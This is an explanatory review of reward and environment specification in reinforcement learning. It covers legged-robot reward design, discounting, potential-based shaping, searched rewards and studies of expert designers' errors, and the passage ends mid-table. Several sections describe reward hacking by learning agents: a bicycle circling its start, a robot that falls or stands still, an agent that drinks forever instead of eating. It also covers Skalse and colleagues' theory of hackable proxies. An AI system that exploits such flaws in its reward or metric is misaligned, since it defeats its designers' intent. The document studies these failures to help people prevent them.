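# Hand-written reward and environment specifications in reinforcement learning: their cost, their errors, and whether automated search reduces the errors

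## What has to be specified before an agent can learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Somebody must be able to score what happened, but nobody needs to know the correct action, whereas in supervised learning people supply correct answers for the program to copy. Engineers use reinforcement learning to control robots, play games and train language models.

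Before learning starts, a designer has to specify what earns reward, what the agent observes, which actions it can take, and how an attempt begins and ends. These choices make up the specification. Designers usually write it by hand, train an agent, look at the result, and revise.

Training a four-legged robot to walk at whatever speed its operator commands shows how much a designer has to specify. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a robot called ANYmal to do this over stairs, slopes and rubble. They simulated 4,096 copies at once on a single graphics processor, finished training in under twenty minutes, and then ran the trained controller on the physical robot.

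### The learning loop

The robot's state is everything that affects what happens next, including the position and speed of every joint and the ground beneath it. The agent receives only an observation, which may leave out much of the state. ANYmal's observation contained the velocity of its body, the direction of gravity, its joint positions and speeds, its previous action, the commanded velocity and 108 measurements of the surrounding terrain. The policy is the rule for choosing an action from an observation. ANYmal's policy was a neural network that chose an action 50 times per simulated second. After each action, the simulator computed the next state, and a formula returned the reward, a single number. Each attempt, called an episode, ended when the robot crashed or 20 seconds had passed.

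Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, and not at the next reward alone. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the notation of Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the training objective is to find the policy π that maximises

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

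Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $T$ is the last step, which can be infinite for a task without a natural end. The symbol τ stands for a whole sequence of states and actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all sequences π might produce.

As a rule of thumb, rewards more than about 1/(1−γ) steps away count for little, where γ is the discount factor. ANYmal's γ was 0.99, which gives roughly 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. The discount therefore helps define the task, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats reward and discount as jointly ranking possible behaviours. For example, a reward of 2 that arrives after 100 steps is worth about 0.73 now if γ is 0.99, and about 1.81 if γ is 0.999. With the same reward function, an agent would choose an immediate reward of 1 over the delayed reward in the first case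 and the delayed reward in the second.

### What the designer fixes for a walking robot

Current software explicitly lists what has to be specified. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulation framework for robot learning, divides an environment into observations, actions, rewards, terminations, commands, curricula (schedules that adjust difficulty as the policy improves) and events such as random pushes. The instruction "walk at the commanded speed" specifies very few of these components. Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) adopted the same division in *mjlab*, a lighter framework, and count shaping rewards and designing curricula among "what matters most" in the work.

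ANYmal's reward had nine terms. Two measured performance on the task by scoring how closely the robot matched the commanded linear and turning velocities, using $\exp(-\text{error}^2/0.25)$ with weights of 1 and 0.5. A third, weighted 2, rewarded steps that kept a foot in the air for more than half a second, which the team added because longer steps look better. The other six penalised vertical bobbing, rolling and pitching, fast or jerky joint motion, motor torque, abrupt changes of target, and collisions, with weights from 4 for bobbing down to 0.00002 for torque. The robot always ended up trotting, but often with a dragging leg or with its body oddly high or low. The team tuned the weights until the policy met all their constraints.

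Other designers have chosen different formulas for the same term. If a robot walks 0.1 m/s slower than commanded and is otherwise on target, it would keep 96% of its linear tracking reward under the ANYmal formula, 99% under the one in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and about 14% under the one in *Around the World* (2026), which was written for a robot weighing 270 grams. A reward that falls off quickly encourages precision but gives almost no guidance to a robot that is still far from the right speed. The penalties vary too. *Around the World* and *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) both weight linear tracking at 3.0 and turning at 1.5, but the weight on slipping feet is 1.5 in one and 0.2 in the other. This comparison of weights is rough because the effect of a weight depends on the formula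 it multiplies.

The choice of observations is open because more information can help in simulation but hurt outside it. In the simulator, the 108 terrain measurements were the true values plus random noise of up to 0.1 m. On the real robot, they came from a map built with a laser scanner. Imperfections in the map caused trouble at high speed, so Rudin and colleagues cut the top commanded speed to 0.6 m/s.

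The most direct action for a policy to output is motor torque. Most designers instead have the policy output a target position for each joint, and a proportional-derivative controller computes the torque that pushes the joint towards its target and damps the motion. *Adapt On-the-Go* (2023) describes this as common practice for quadrupeds with 12 joints. It makes learning easier, but the designer then has to choose how hard the controller pushes.

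Starting poses are harder to specify when the ground is uneven. The obvious method, randomly perturbing a standing pose, often puts the robot's feet inside the ground. Engineers avoid this by starting the robot on a small flat patch and letting it walk off, as Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) recount in *Position*.

Someone must also decide which speeds the robot practises and for how long. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) draws speed commands of up to 1 m/s in each direction and holds each one for a whole episode, so the robot never has to change speed mid-episode. *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* holds each command for three to six seconds.

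The designer must also specify when a fall ends the episode. ANYmal's episode ended when its body touched something, while contact at a knee or shank brought only a small penalty. In *Learning to Walk With Less*, the episode ends when any part other than a foot touches the ground. This stricter rule keeps the policy from exploiting strange, non-upright postures, but it also cuts off stumbles from which the robot might have recovered. If the reward's penalties outweigh its positive terms at most steps, falling immediately gives a better return than walking, because ending the episode stops the losses.

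Even the time limit has to be handled carefully. Reaching it doesn't mean the policy failed, so when time ran out, Rudin and colleagues added an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. This raised total reward by roughly 10% to 20%.

How much of this work carries over depends on the robot. The team reused the rewards and algorithm settings unchanged for an older ANYmal and for one with an arm on its back. The smaller Unitree A1 needed lower torque penalties, a softer controller and new default joint positions. Cassie, a two-legged robot, did not walk properly until the team added a reward for standing on one foot.

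### Modelling, shaping and measuring

Some of these choices describe the world, which Park and colleagues call modelling, and others only make learning easier, which they call environment shaping. Rudin and colleagues did both. They modelled the real robot's sensors by adding noise to the simulated ones at levels based on measurements from the robot. They shaped the environment by starting the robots on stairs with 5 cm steps and raising the steps to 20 cm as the robots succeeded, since the low steps were only there to help the robots learn to climb higher ones.

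It can be hard to tell whether a reward term is part of the task or shaping, because the code looks the same in both cases. A torque penalty, for example, is part of the task if the robot's owner cares about motor wear, but it is shaping if its only purpose is to steer training towards a smoother gait.

Park and colleagues also describe each part without shaping. The table lists these unshaped versions beside the choices made for ANYmal.

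| Part | ANYmal | Unshaped version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Nine weighted terms | The true objective alone |
| Observation | Selected body, joint and terrain measurements | The entire simulator state |
| Action | Target joint positions | Motor torques |
| Starting state | Terrain matched to the robot's progress | One nominal pose |
| End of episode | Body contact or 20 seconds | A time limit only |

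Three definitions follow from the distinction. Suppose the robot will work in many buildings. No one can model them all, so the engineers model a sample of staircases, ramps and floors, and split the sample in two. The test environment is a set of pairs $\langle \hat e_{\text{sim},i}, r\rangle$, each a simulated sample together with a statement $r$ of the task, and it serves only to evaluate finished policies. The reference environment is a separate set of samples that the designer may study while making choices. The shaped environment is what the designer makes out of the reference environment, and training takes place there:

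$$\mathcal{E}^{\text{shaped}} = f(\mathcal{E}^{\text{ref}})$$

The shaping function $f$ contains every change made to help the agent learn. Finding a good $f$ is a two-level problem because evaluating each candidate requires a full training run. Potential-based shaping, one kind of added reward, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but the terms designers add by hand usually lack this guarantee.

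The training reward is likewise separate from the task metric, the measure by which a designer judges the finished policy. For ANYmal, the metric was a success rate, the share of robots that crossed a stretch of terrain without their bodies touching anything. It was close to 100% on stairs with steps of up to 20 cm. Training reward would have been a poor substitute because better policies moved on to harder terrain and so collected less reward. The team had to switch off this curriculum to compare policies by total reward.

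*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for not training an agent directly on the metric it will be judged by. A reward that matches this metric exactly is often sparse, for example 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and can be hard for agents to learn from. Practitioners therefore replace it with a dense reward, which also gives credit for partial progress, but the agent is then maximising something other than the metric.

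### Three reasons for a robot that stands still

If a robot does not move after training, the fault may lie in the reward, because standing still may be the policy that maximizes it. At a commanded speed of 0.75 m/s, ANYmal's formula still gives a motionless robot about a tenth of the linear tracking reward. If walking adds penalties greater than the remaining nine tenths, and nothing else differs, standing still is the best policy under the specification. A specification error is this kind of mismatch between what the specification makes best and what the designer wanted. A stronger learning algorithm would only find the unwanted policy more reliably.

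A reward may also be correct but impossible to learn from. If the robot earns 1 for reaching the far side of the stairs and nothing otherwise, random leg movements never get it there, so every attempt scores zero and training has nothing to build on. Park and colleagues saw this with a simulated robot hand, whose score fell from 38,777 to 0 when they substituted a sparse reward. In this case, a better algorithm, or one that explores more widely, could help. Roy likewise distinguishes the problem of exploration from the problem of alignment, by which he means whether the learned behaviour matches the designer's intentions.

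The remaining possibility is an overfit reward, which works well with the algorithm and settings the designer tuned it on but poorly with others. For example, a colleague might copy the nine weights, change the learning rate, and get a robot that never takes a step, even though the best policy under that reward may well be to walk. Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that rewards can overfit in this way, and found similar evidence when they observed experts designing rewards.

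Distinguishing these problems matters because fixing one can cause another. For example, adding dense terms to a sparse reward gives the agent something to learn from, but each added term could also make the wrong policy earn the most reward.

### Two open questions

Park and colleagues say that writing specifications by hand is the primary bottleneck in reinforcement learning for robotics. They observe that practitioners tend to leave a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, at its default settings and spend their effort on the environment. Rudin and colleagues stressed training time instead, since a single run could take days or weeks. Long runs also slow down specification by hand, because a designer who works by trial and error needs a new run for every revision. But Rudin and colleagues reused one reward across several ANYmal robots, which suggests that some of the hand work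 needs doing only once.

The other question is whether automating the work would reduce the errors. A program can propose specifications, train a policy under each and keep those whose policies do best in the test environment. Park and colleagues expect such a search to reject a shaped environment that has departed from the original task. They take the task as already defined, and their expectation holds only if $r$, the statement of the task used for testing, measures what people want. If $r$ is wrong, the search will favour specifications whose policies exploit the mistake.

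## What theory says about changing and searching for rewards

A program can search for a better reward only if a separate standard defines "better". Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, based theirs on evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but each animal learns from more immediate signals such as hunger and pain.

### The reward design problem

Their definition starts with a learning agent $A$, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions and a range of environments. For each candidate $R$, the agent learns in a randomly drawn environment $e$ and produces a history $h$, the full record of what it encountered and did. A fitness function $F$ turns each history into a score. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average fitness:

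$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[F\big(h(A, R, e)\big)\right]$$

The agent learns from $R$ and never receives $F$, which is used only to rank the results. $F$ can therefore take forms that would not work as a training reward, such as a single score at the end of a lifetime. For a robot, $F$ would usually be the task metric applied to the finished policy. Singh and colleagues instead summed fitness over the agent's whole life, including its mistakes while learning.

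In one of their experiments, the agent moved around a grid of 36 squares with two boxes. Food inside a box escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the lid. $F$ counted meals, but food appeared only in the second half of the agent's 20,000 steps. The team tried more than 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 at most steps but −0.01 while a box was half open, so it encouraged opening boxes even when they were empty. Agents with this reward practised on the boxes for 10,000 steps and ate at a nearly constant rate once food arrived. Agents whose reward depended only on whether they had eaten had to start learning about the boxes then. Another search, on the team's Hungry Thirsty task, favoured rewards that penalised thirst, although $F$ counted only eating.

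### Why a limited learner can need a different reward

If the candidate rewards include the designer's own objective, the best candidate can't score worse than that objective. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, proposed that it scores better when the agent has some limit, such as a short planning horizon or poor observations. They conjectured that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a different reward, since it could maximise the objective directly.

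The experiment testing this used a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in another corridor. The designer's objective gave a reward of 1 for each worm eaten. The agent chose its moves by planning a fixed number of steps ahead, and the longest trip to a worm took eight steps. An agent that plans only three steps ahead moves at random when no worm is within three steps, because it has no reason to prefer any move.

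The team therefore added a term equal to $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. This term rewards the agent for doing things it hasn't done recently. They then searched for the best weights on eating and on this term. The new reward made no difference for agents that couldn't plan or could plan eight or more steps ahead. For agents in between, it helped a great deal and sometimes made up for two missing steps of planning.

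In a second experiment, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead but couldn't see the worm until it was on the same square.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Designer's objective as reward | 0.0000086 |
| Random moves | 0.0060 |
| Best searched reward | 0.0745 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

The designer's objective was correct by definition, but an agent trained on it did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward found by search gave a weight of 0.989 to trying neglected actions and 0.147 to eating.

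The environments were tiny, and the search only had to set two weights because the researchers had already chosen an extra term they expected to help. But the results show that the best training reward depends on the learner as well as the task, which is a reason to expect overfit rewards. A reward that makes up for one algorithm's weakness may be useless or harmful to an algorithm with a different weakness, so a designer who changes algorithms may have to search again. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh also developed a method that adjusts the reward gradually during the agent's lifetime, with formal convergence guarantees.

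### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can also add guidance without a search by restricting the form of the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assigned every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

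$$b(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that runs through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential is added when the agent arrives at a state and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. Only the terms for the first and last states remain. The agent's actions can't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, so if $\Phi(s_N)$ is zero, the bonus shifts the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. The same holds for episodes that never end, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because the final term approaches zero.

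Without discounting, an agent that leaves a state and comes back therefore collects a total bonus of $\Phi(s) - \Phi(s) = 0$. With discounting, a loop can produce a small gain or loss, but the later bonuses cancel it exactly.

A naive bonus for progress lacks this balance. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for each ordinary step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 each time. With no discount or time limit, the bicycle can earn more by repeating this than by finishing. If the designer instead uses potentials that rise by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward gains an extra 3 and a step back loses an extra 3, so the pair of steps loses 2, as it did with no bonus. Klassen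 also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without the potential-based form changes the best policy in some tasks. A designer who knows nothing more about the task can therefore be sure of preserving the best policy only by using a potential-based bonus.

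The final potential has to be zero because it would otherwise depend on where the agent chooses to finish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with zero potential, the bonus makes the first worth $1000\gamma$ and the second worth $100 + 10\gamma$. The agent wrongly prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, as every discount factor in common use does. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the correct choice.

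The same rule applies when a time limit ends an episode, since any state can then be the last. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential in another where the agent passes through it. Adding an estimate of future rewards at the time limit, as Rudin and colleagues did for ANYmal, treats the episode as if it continued, so the last state should then keep its potential.

The guarantee concerns which policy is best, but a learner may still fail to find that policy. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. A good potential therefore gives the agent better starting estimates, while a poor one can slow its learning.

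### How ending rules change the best policy

Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of −1 per step and +10 when it reaches a goal 15 steps away, and a fall ends the episode. Without discounting, reaching the goal returns −15 + 10 = −5 and falling on the first step returns −1, so the best policy is to fall immediately.

The designer might respond by adding a survival bonus of 2 per step, so that each step is worth +1. Reaching the goal now returns 15 + 10 = 25, but a robot that stands still until a 1,000-step time limit gets 1,000.

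| Behaviour | Return at −1 per step | Return at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Falls at once | −1 | 1 |
| Reaches the goal | −5 | 25 |
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Discounting doesn't solve the problem. Under the survival bonus with γ at 0.99, reaching the goal is worth about 23, while standing still is worth about 100.

The bonus adds the same amount to the reward at every step. Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that adding a constant preserves the best policies if all possible trajectories from a state have the same length. Most tasks with a goal or a way to fail don't meet that condition. Here the three behaviours collect the bonus 1, 15 and 1,000 times, so it can change which behaviour is best.

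With discounting, the survival bonus is a potential-based bonus that breaks the rule about final states. If γ is 0.99 and every state has a potential of −200, the bonus at each step is 0.99 × (−200) + 200 = 2. To keep the guarantee, the designer would have to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode, and the bonus on the last step would then be 200. Receiving 2 per step forever has the same discounted value, so the bonus would no longer give the robot a reason to delay finishing.

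Another fix is to keep the reward of −1 per step and penalise falling, but the penalty needed depends on where episodes start. From 15 steps away, any penalty above 4 makes reaching the goal the better choice. From 40 steps away, reaching the goal returns −30, so the penalty has to exceed 29.

### Searching over whole specifications

Since the parts interact, a search that changes only the reward may miss good combinations. Park and colleagues extend the problem to every part of the specification. In the notation introduced earlier, where $f$ is the shaping function, they look for

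$$\max_{f} \; J(\pi^*; \mathcal{E}^{\text{test}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; J\big(\pi; f(\mathcal{E}^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The inner loop trains a policy in the shaped environment, and the outer loop scores that policy in the unshaped test environment. Park and colleagues point out that engineers who revise a specification by hand are trying to solve the same problem.

Read literally, the formula assumes that training finds the best possible policy in the shaped environment. If training always found the best policy, designers would have little reason to shape the reward, because training on the true objective would already work. The formula makes more sense if $\pi^*$ means the policy the algorithm actually finds, as in Singh and colleagues' definition.

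Every revision of $f$ uses the score from the test environment, which is supposed to serve only for evaluation. After many rounds, a search could settle on a specification that happens to suit those staircases. To get an unbiased final score, a designer would need a third set of environments not used in the search.

Widening the search also removes a guarantee, because Ng and colleagues' theorem covers only added rewards. For example, if the policy outputs joint targets for a fixed controller to follow, rather than motor torques, the robot can no longer produce some torques. If the best policy needs them, no policy in the shaped environment can match it. The outer loop can detect this only if it has another specification that does better.

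### When a proxy is safe to maximise

All of this takes the designer's objective as correct. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an agent can safely maximise a proxy reward that differs from the true one. They call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

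$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Otherwise the pair is unhackable, which means that an increase in one return never comes with a decrease in the other. Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. One reward may be trivial, giving all policies the same return, or the two may be equivalent, ranking all policies identically. Adding a potential-based bonus to a reward, for example, produces an equivalent reward.

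Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

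The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. If it cleans each room with probability 0.5, its average proxy reward is 1.0 and its average true reward is 1.5. If it instead cleans the attic with probability 0.6, the bedroom with probability 0.5 and the kitchen never, the average proxy reward rises to 1.1 and the average true reward falls to 1.1.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. It assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that for at least one policy in the set, every small enough change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on such a set must be equivalent. The set of all policies that may choose actions at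 random meets this condition. So does the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed positive margin of the best, so ignoring bad policies doesn't avoid the result.

The proof relies on return being a weighted sum. If $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy π takes action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, d^\pi(s,a)$$

In an open set of policies, a policy's visit counts can shift in any direction that the environment allows. Some shift therefore raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other, unless the two rewards increase in the same direction.

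Skalse and colleagues proved, however, that for any reward and any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the reward. This covers the set of all deterministic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. Because the theorem only guarantees that such a proxy exists, the one a designer has written may still be hackable.

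The main objection is that training visits only some policies. A pair is hackable even if the agent would never come across the two policies that the rewards rank differently, or if the difference between them is negligible. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition "arguably too strict". The definition also counts policies that are better than the proxy suggests, which an agent is unlikely to find by maximising the proxy. They propose that later work weight each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that we can't tell from hackability whether the policy an agent learns is good or bad.

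A less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses in its proofs, concerns only the policy that maximises the proxy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the one already in use. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. This definition is closer to what a designer needs to know, but it still assumes that training finds this policy.

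Learners that don't reach that policy can have other problems. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient methods, which make high-scoring actions or outputs more likely. If the proxy scores a bad output above the learner's current average but below the best output, the learner can stall near the bad output, even though fully maximising the proxy would lead to the best one. The unhackability theorems rule out a general guarantee for imperfect proxies, but the actual damage depends on the learner and has to be measured.

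Simulators raise the same difficulty. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies unless the two agree on the whole ranking. Restricting the set to finitely many policies guarantees that the problem can be avoided for rewards, but not for simulators. Park and colleagues' test environment is also simulated, so a policy can score best in the outer loop and still do worse than another on the robot.

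### What a search can guarantee

If the designer's original reward is among the candidates, the highest expected $F$ among them is at least as high as the original's. In practice, a search has to estimate $F$ from a limited number of training runs, so it may pick a reward that scored well by chance. Sorg and colleagues guarded against this by choosing rewards on runs of 10,000 steps and evaluating the chosen rewards on runs of 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials.

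Like Park and colleagues, Knox trusts an outer loop to limit harm from shaping if the loop uses an unshaped reward or fitness function. $F$ may also be easier to write correctly than a training reward, since it doesn't have to guide the agent at every step. But a search can't rank candidates that all score zero, and a mistake in $F$ still steers it toward the wrong ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of automated reward search, similarly notes that higher scores don't by themselves establish better alignment with what designers intended.

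An outer loop compares only the policies it has trained, so the theorem for open sets doesn't imply that $F$ must disagree harmfully with people's wishes. However, the number of pairs that $F$ could rank wrongly grows quickly with the size of the search. Ten trained policies form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950.

In the example of the robot 15 steps from its goal, the reward that a search selects depends on $F$. Suppose the search compares the original reward, the version with the survival bonus and a version that gives 20 at the goal instead of 10. If training finds the best policy each time, the robot falls under the first reward, stands still under the second and walks to the goal under the third. When $F$ is the share of attempts that reach the goal, the search selects the third reward. When $F$ is the share of attempts without a fall, the second and third tie. When $F$ is the number of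 steps spent upright, the search selects the second reward and cannot find a result that scores higher than a robot that never moves.

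## Surveys and observation of people who write rewards

The circling bicycle and the robot that falls at once show that a plausible reward can make bad behavior optimal, but not how often designers write such rewards. A few research teams have studied this by asking practitioners how they work, watching them design rewards, and checking the rewards in published papers.

### How practitioners describe their work

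Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from two American universities and the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies. All of them had designed a reward in the past year, and half had most recently worked on a robotics task. Twenty-two of the 24 (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error.

Respondents could give several answers about how they wrote the first version of a reward. Relying on intuition about how the agent would learn and using a reward someone else had written were each chosen by 15 respondents, while only 10 started by specifying a performance objective. To judge a reward, 18 watched the agent after training and 15 plotted a performance metric. Two scored example trajectories, the only listed method that doesn't need a training run.

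Seven respondents had corrected a specification error by changing the reward to close a loophole they had seen an agent exploit. Thirteen had changed the reward because learning had stalled, and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings for the same reason. This fits poorly with Park and colleagues' observation that practitioners tend to leave the algorithm alone and work on the environment. However, the sample is small, and the survey didn't record how long each kind of change took.

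### Thirty designers and a small grid

Designers can't report errors they never noticed, so Booth and colleagues also watched people write rewards for Hungry Thirsty, the task from Singh and colleagues' experiments. The task is simple enough that a computer can work out the best policy under any reward.

The agent moves around a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with water in one corner, food in another and walls between some squares. In each of 200 steps, it moves one square, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating keeps it fed for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which returns with a 10% probability at each later step. The task metric is the number of steps the agent spends fed.

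The designer sets four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. The task metric, written as rewards in that order, is [0, 0, 1, 1].

The 30 participants came from four research universities and included 17 PhD students, five master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Booth and colleagues counted them as experts because they had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. A graph showed the task metric while an agent trained. Participants whose agents finished in the top ten earned an extra $10.

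Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Every available algorithm could learn from the unshaped reward [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of participants shaped the reward anyway.

The team checked the submitted rewards with value iteration, which calculates a near-optimal policy from the rules of the task instead of learning one by trial and error. A reward passed if its best policy kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy under the task metric did. A reward that failed was therefore wrong for the task, regardless of how a learning algorithm performed with it.

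Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. Participants had to write a reward that worked in every layout, so the other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task.

The failure rate depends on the difficulty of the task. The first 12 participants used the larger grid, and four of their rewards passed in the hardest layout. After seeing them struggle, the team switched to the smaller grid, where ten of 18 passed. The overall failure rate of 53% combines these two versions of one task, so it isn't an error rate for reward design in general. The results do show that people with training in the subject can misstate a task that has only four numbers to set.

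### Why drinking forever can be the best policy

One participant submitted the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], reasoning that the best state was fed and not thirsty, the worst was hungry and thirsty, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This ranking is sensible because a thirsty agent can't eat. But the agent gets 0.3 for every step it is hungry and not thirsty, so it can collect reward indefinitely by staying at the water and drinking.

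On the smaller grid, opposite corners are up to nine steps apart. Suppose the agent walks to the food without getting thirsty, then eats for ten steps, the average time before it gets thirsty again. Without discounting, the rewards are as follows.

| Behaviour | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 2.7 |
| Eats, not thirsty | 9 | 9.0 |
| Eats once more as thirst returns | 1 | −0.35 |
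| Walks back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9.0 |
| **Whole trip** | **28** | **2.35** |
| **Stays at the water and drinks** | **28** | **8.4** |

Even this trip takes luck, because the probability of reaching the food before thirst returns is $0.9^9$, or about 39%. An agent that turns back early receives the penalty for being hungry and thirsty without having eaten. The best policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat. Under the task metric, the same trip scores 10 and drinking scores 0.

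Another participant's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], passed in the adjacent layout and failed in the opposite one. When the food is three steps away, a lucky trip takes 16 steps and earns 10.85, more than the 8 earned by drinking for 16 steps. When the food is nine steps away, a lucky trip earns 13.55, less than the 14 earned by drinking for the same number of steps. A designer who watched agents only in easy layouts would not see this failure.

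While working, this participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The submitted reward still gave 0.5 for that state.

Booth and colleagues think the main cause of these errors is that designers rate how good each state is and neglect how rewards add up. In their notes, 83% of participants assigned rewards by comparing how good the states were, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit a state. After settling the best and worst states, one participant said of another state, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

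The explanation fits the drinking example well, but it is based on how the team categorized what people said aloud. Nobody has tested whether telling designers to think about accumulated reward would prevent the errors. Awareness alone may not be enough, since the participant who foresaw the problem submitted a faulty reward anyway.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had overfit their rewards. They trained agents on every reward that each participant had tried, using standard versions of the algorithms PPO, A2C and DDQN. They called a submitted reward overfit if, under at least one algorithm, a reward the participant had rejected kept the agent fed for at least 20,000 more steps over 5,000 training episodes, or at least four more steps per episode on average.

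By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfit their rewards. The count leaves out people who tried only one reward or whose reward failed even in the easiest layout. In one example, a participant rejected a reward that kept DDQN agents fed for about 28 steps per episode and submitted one that kept them fed for about 0.2 steps.

The measure makes overfitting easy to find, since a rejected reward has to win under only one of three algorithms. When the team instead averaged performance over all three, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit. Both versions also leave out the algorithm settings the participant had chosen, so they can't distinguish a reward that worked well only with those settings from one that was a poor choice with any.

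A larger set of experiments without participants addresses this more directly. The team built 5,196 rewards by giving each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. They repeated this with different discount factors γ and different learning rates α, which control how much each experience changes the table.

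For each setting, the team ranked the rewards by how long agents stayed fed during training. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of rewards, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Neural networks take much longer to train, so the comparison between algorithms used only 107 rewards, all written by participants.

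| Settings compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
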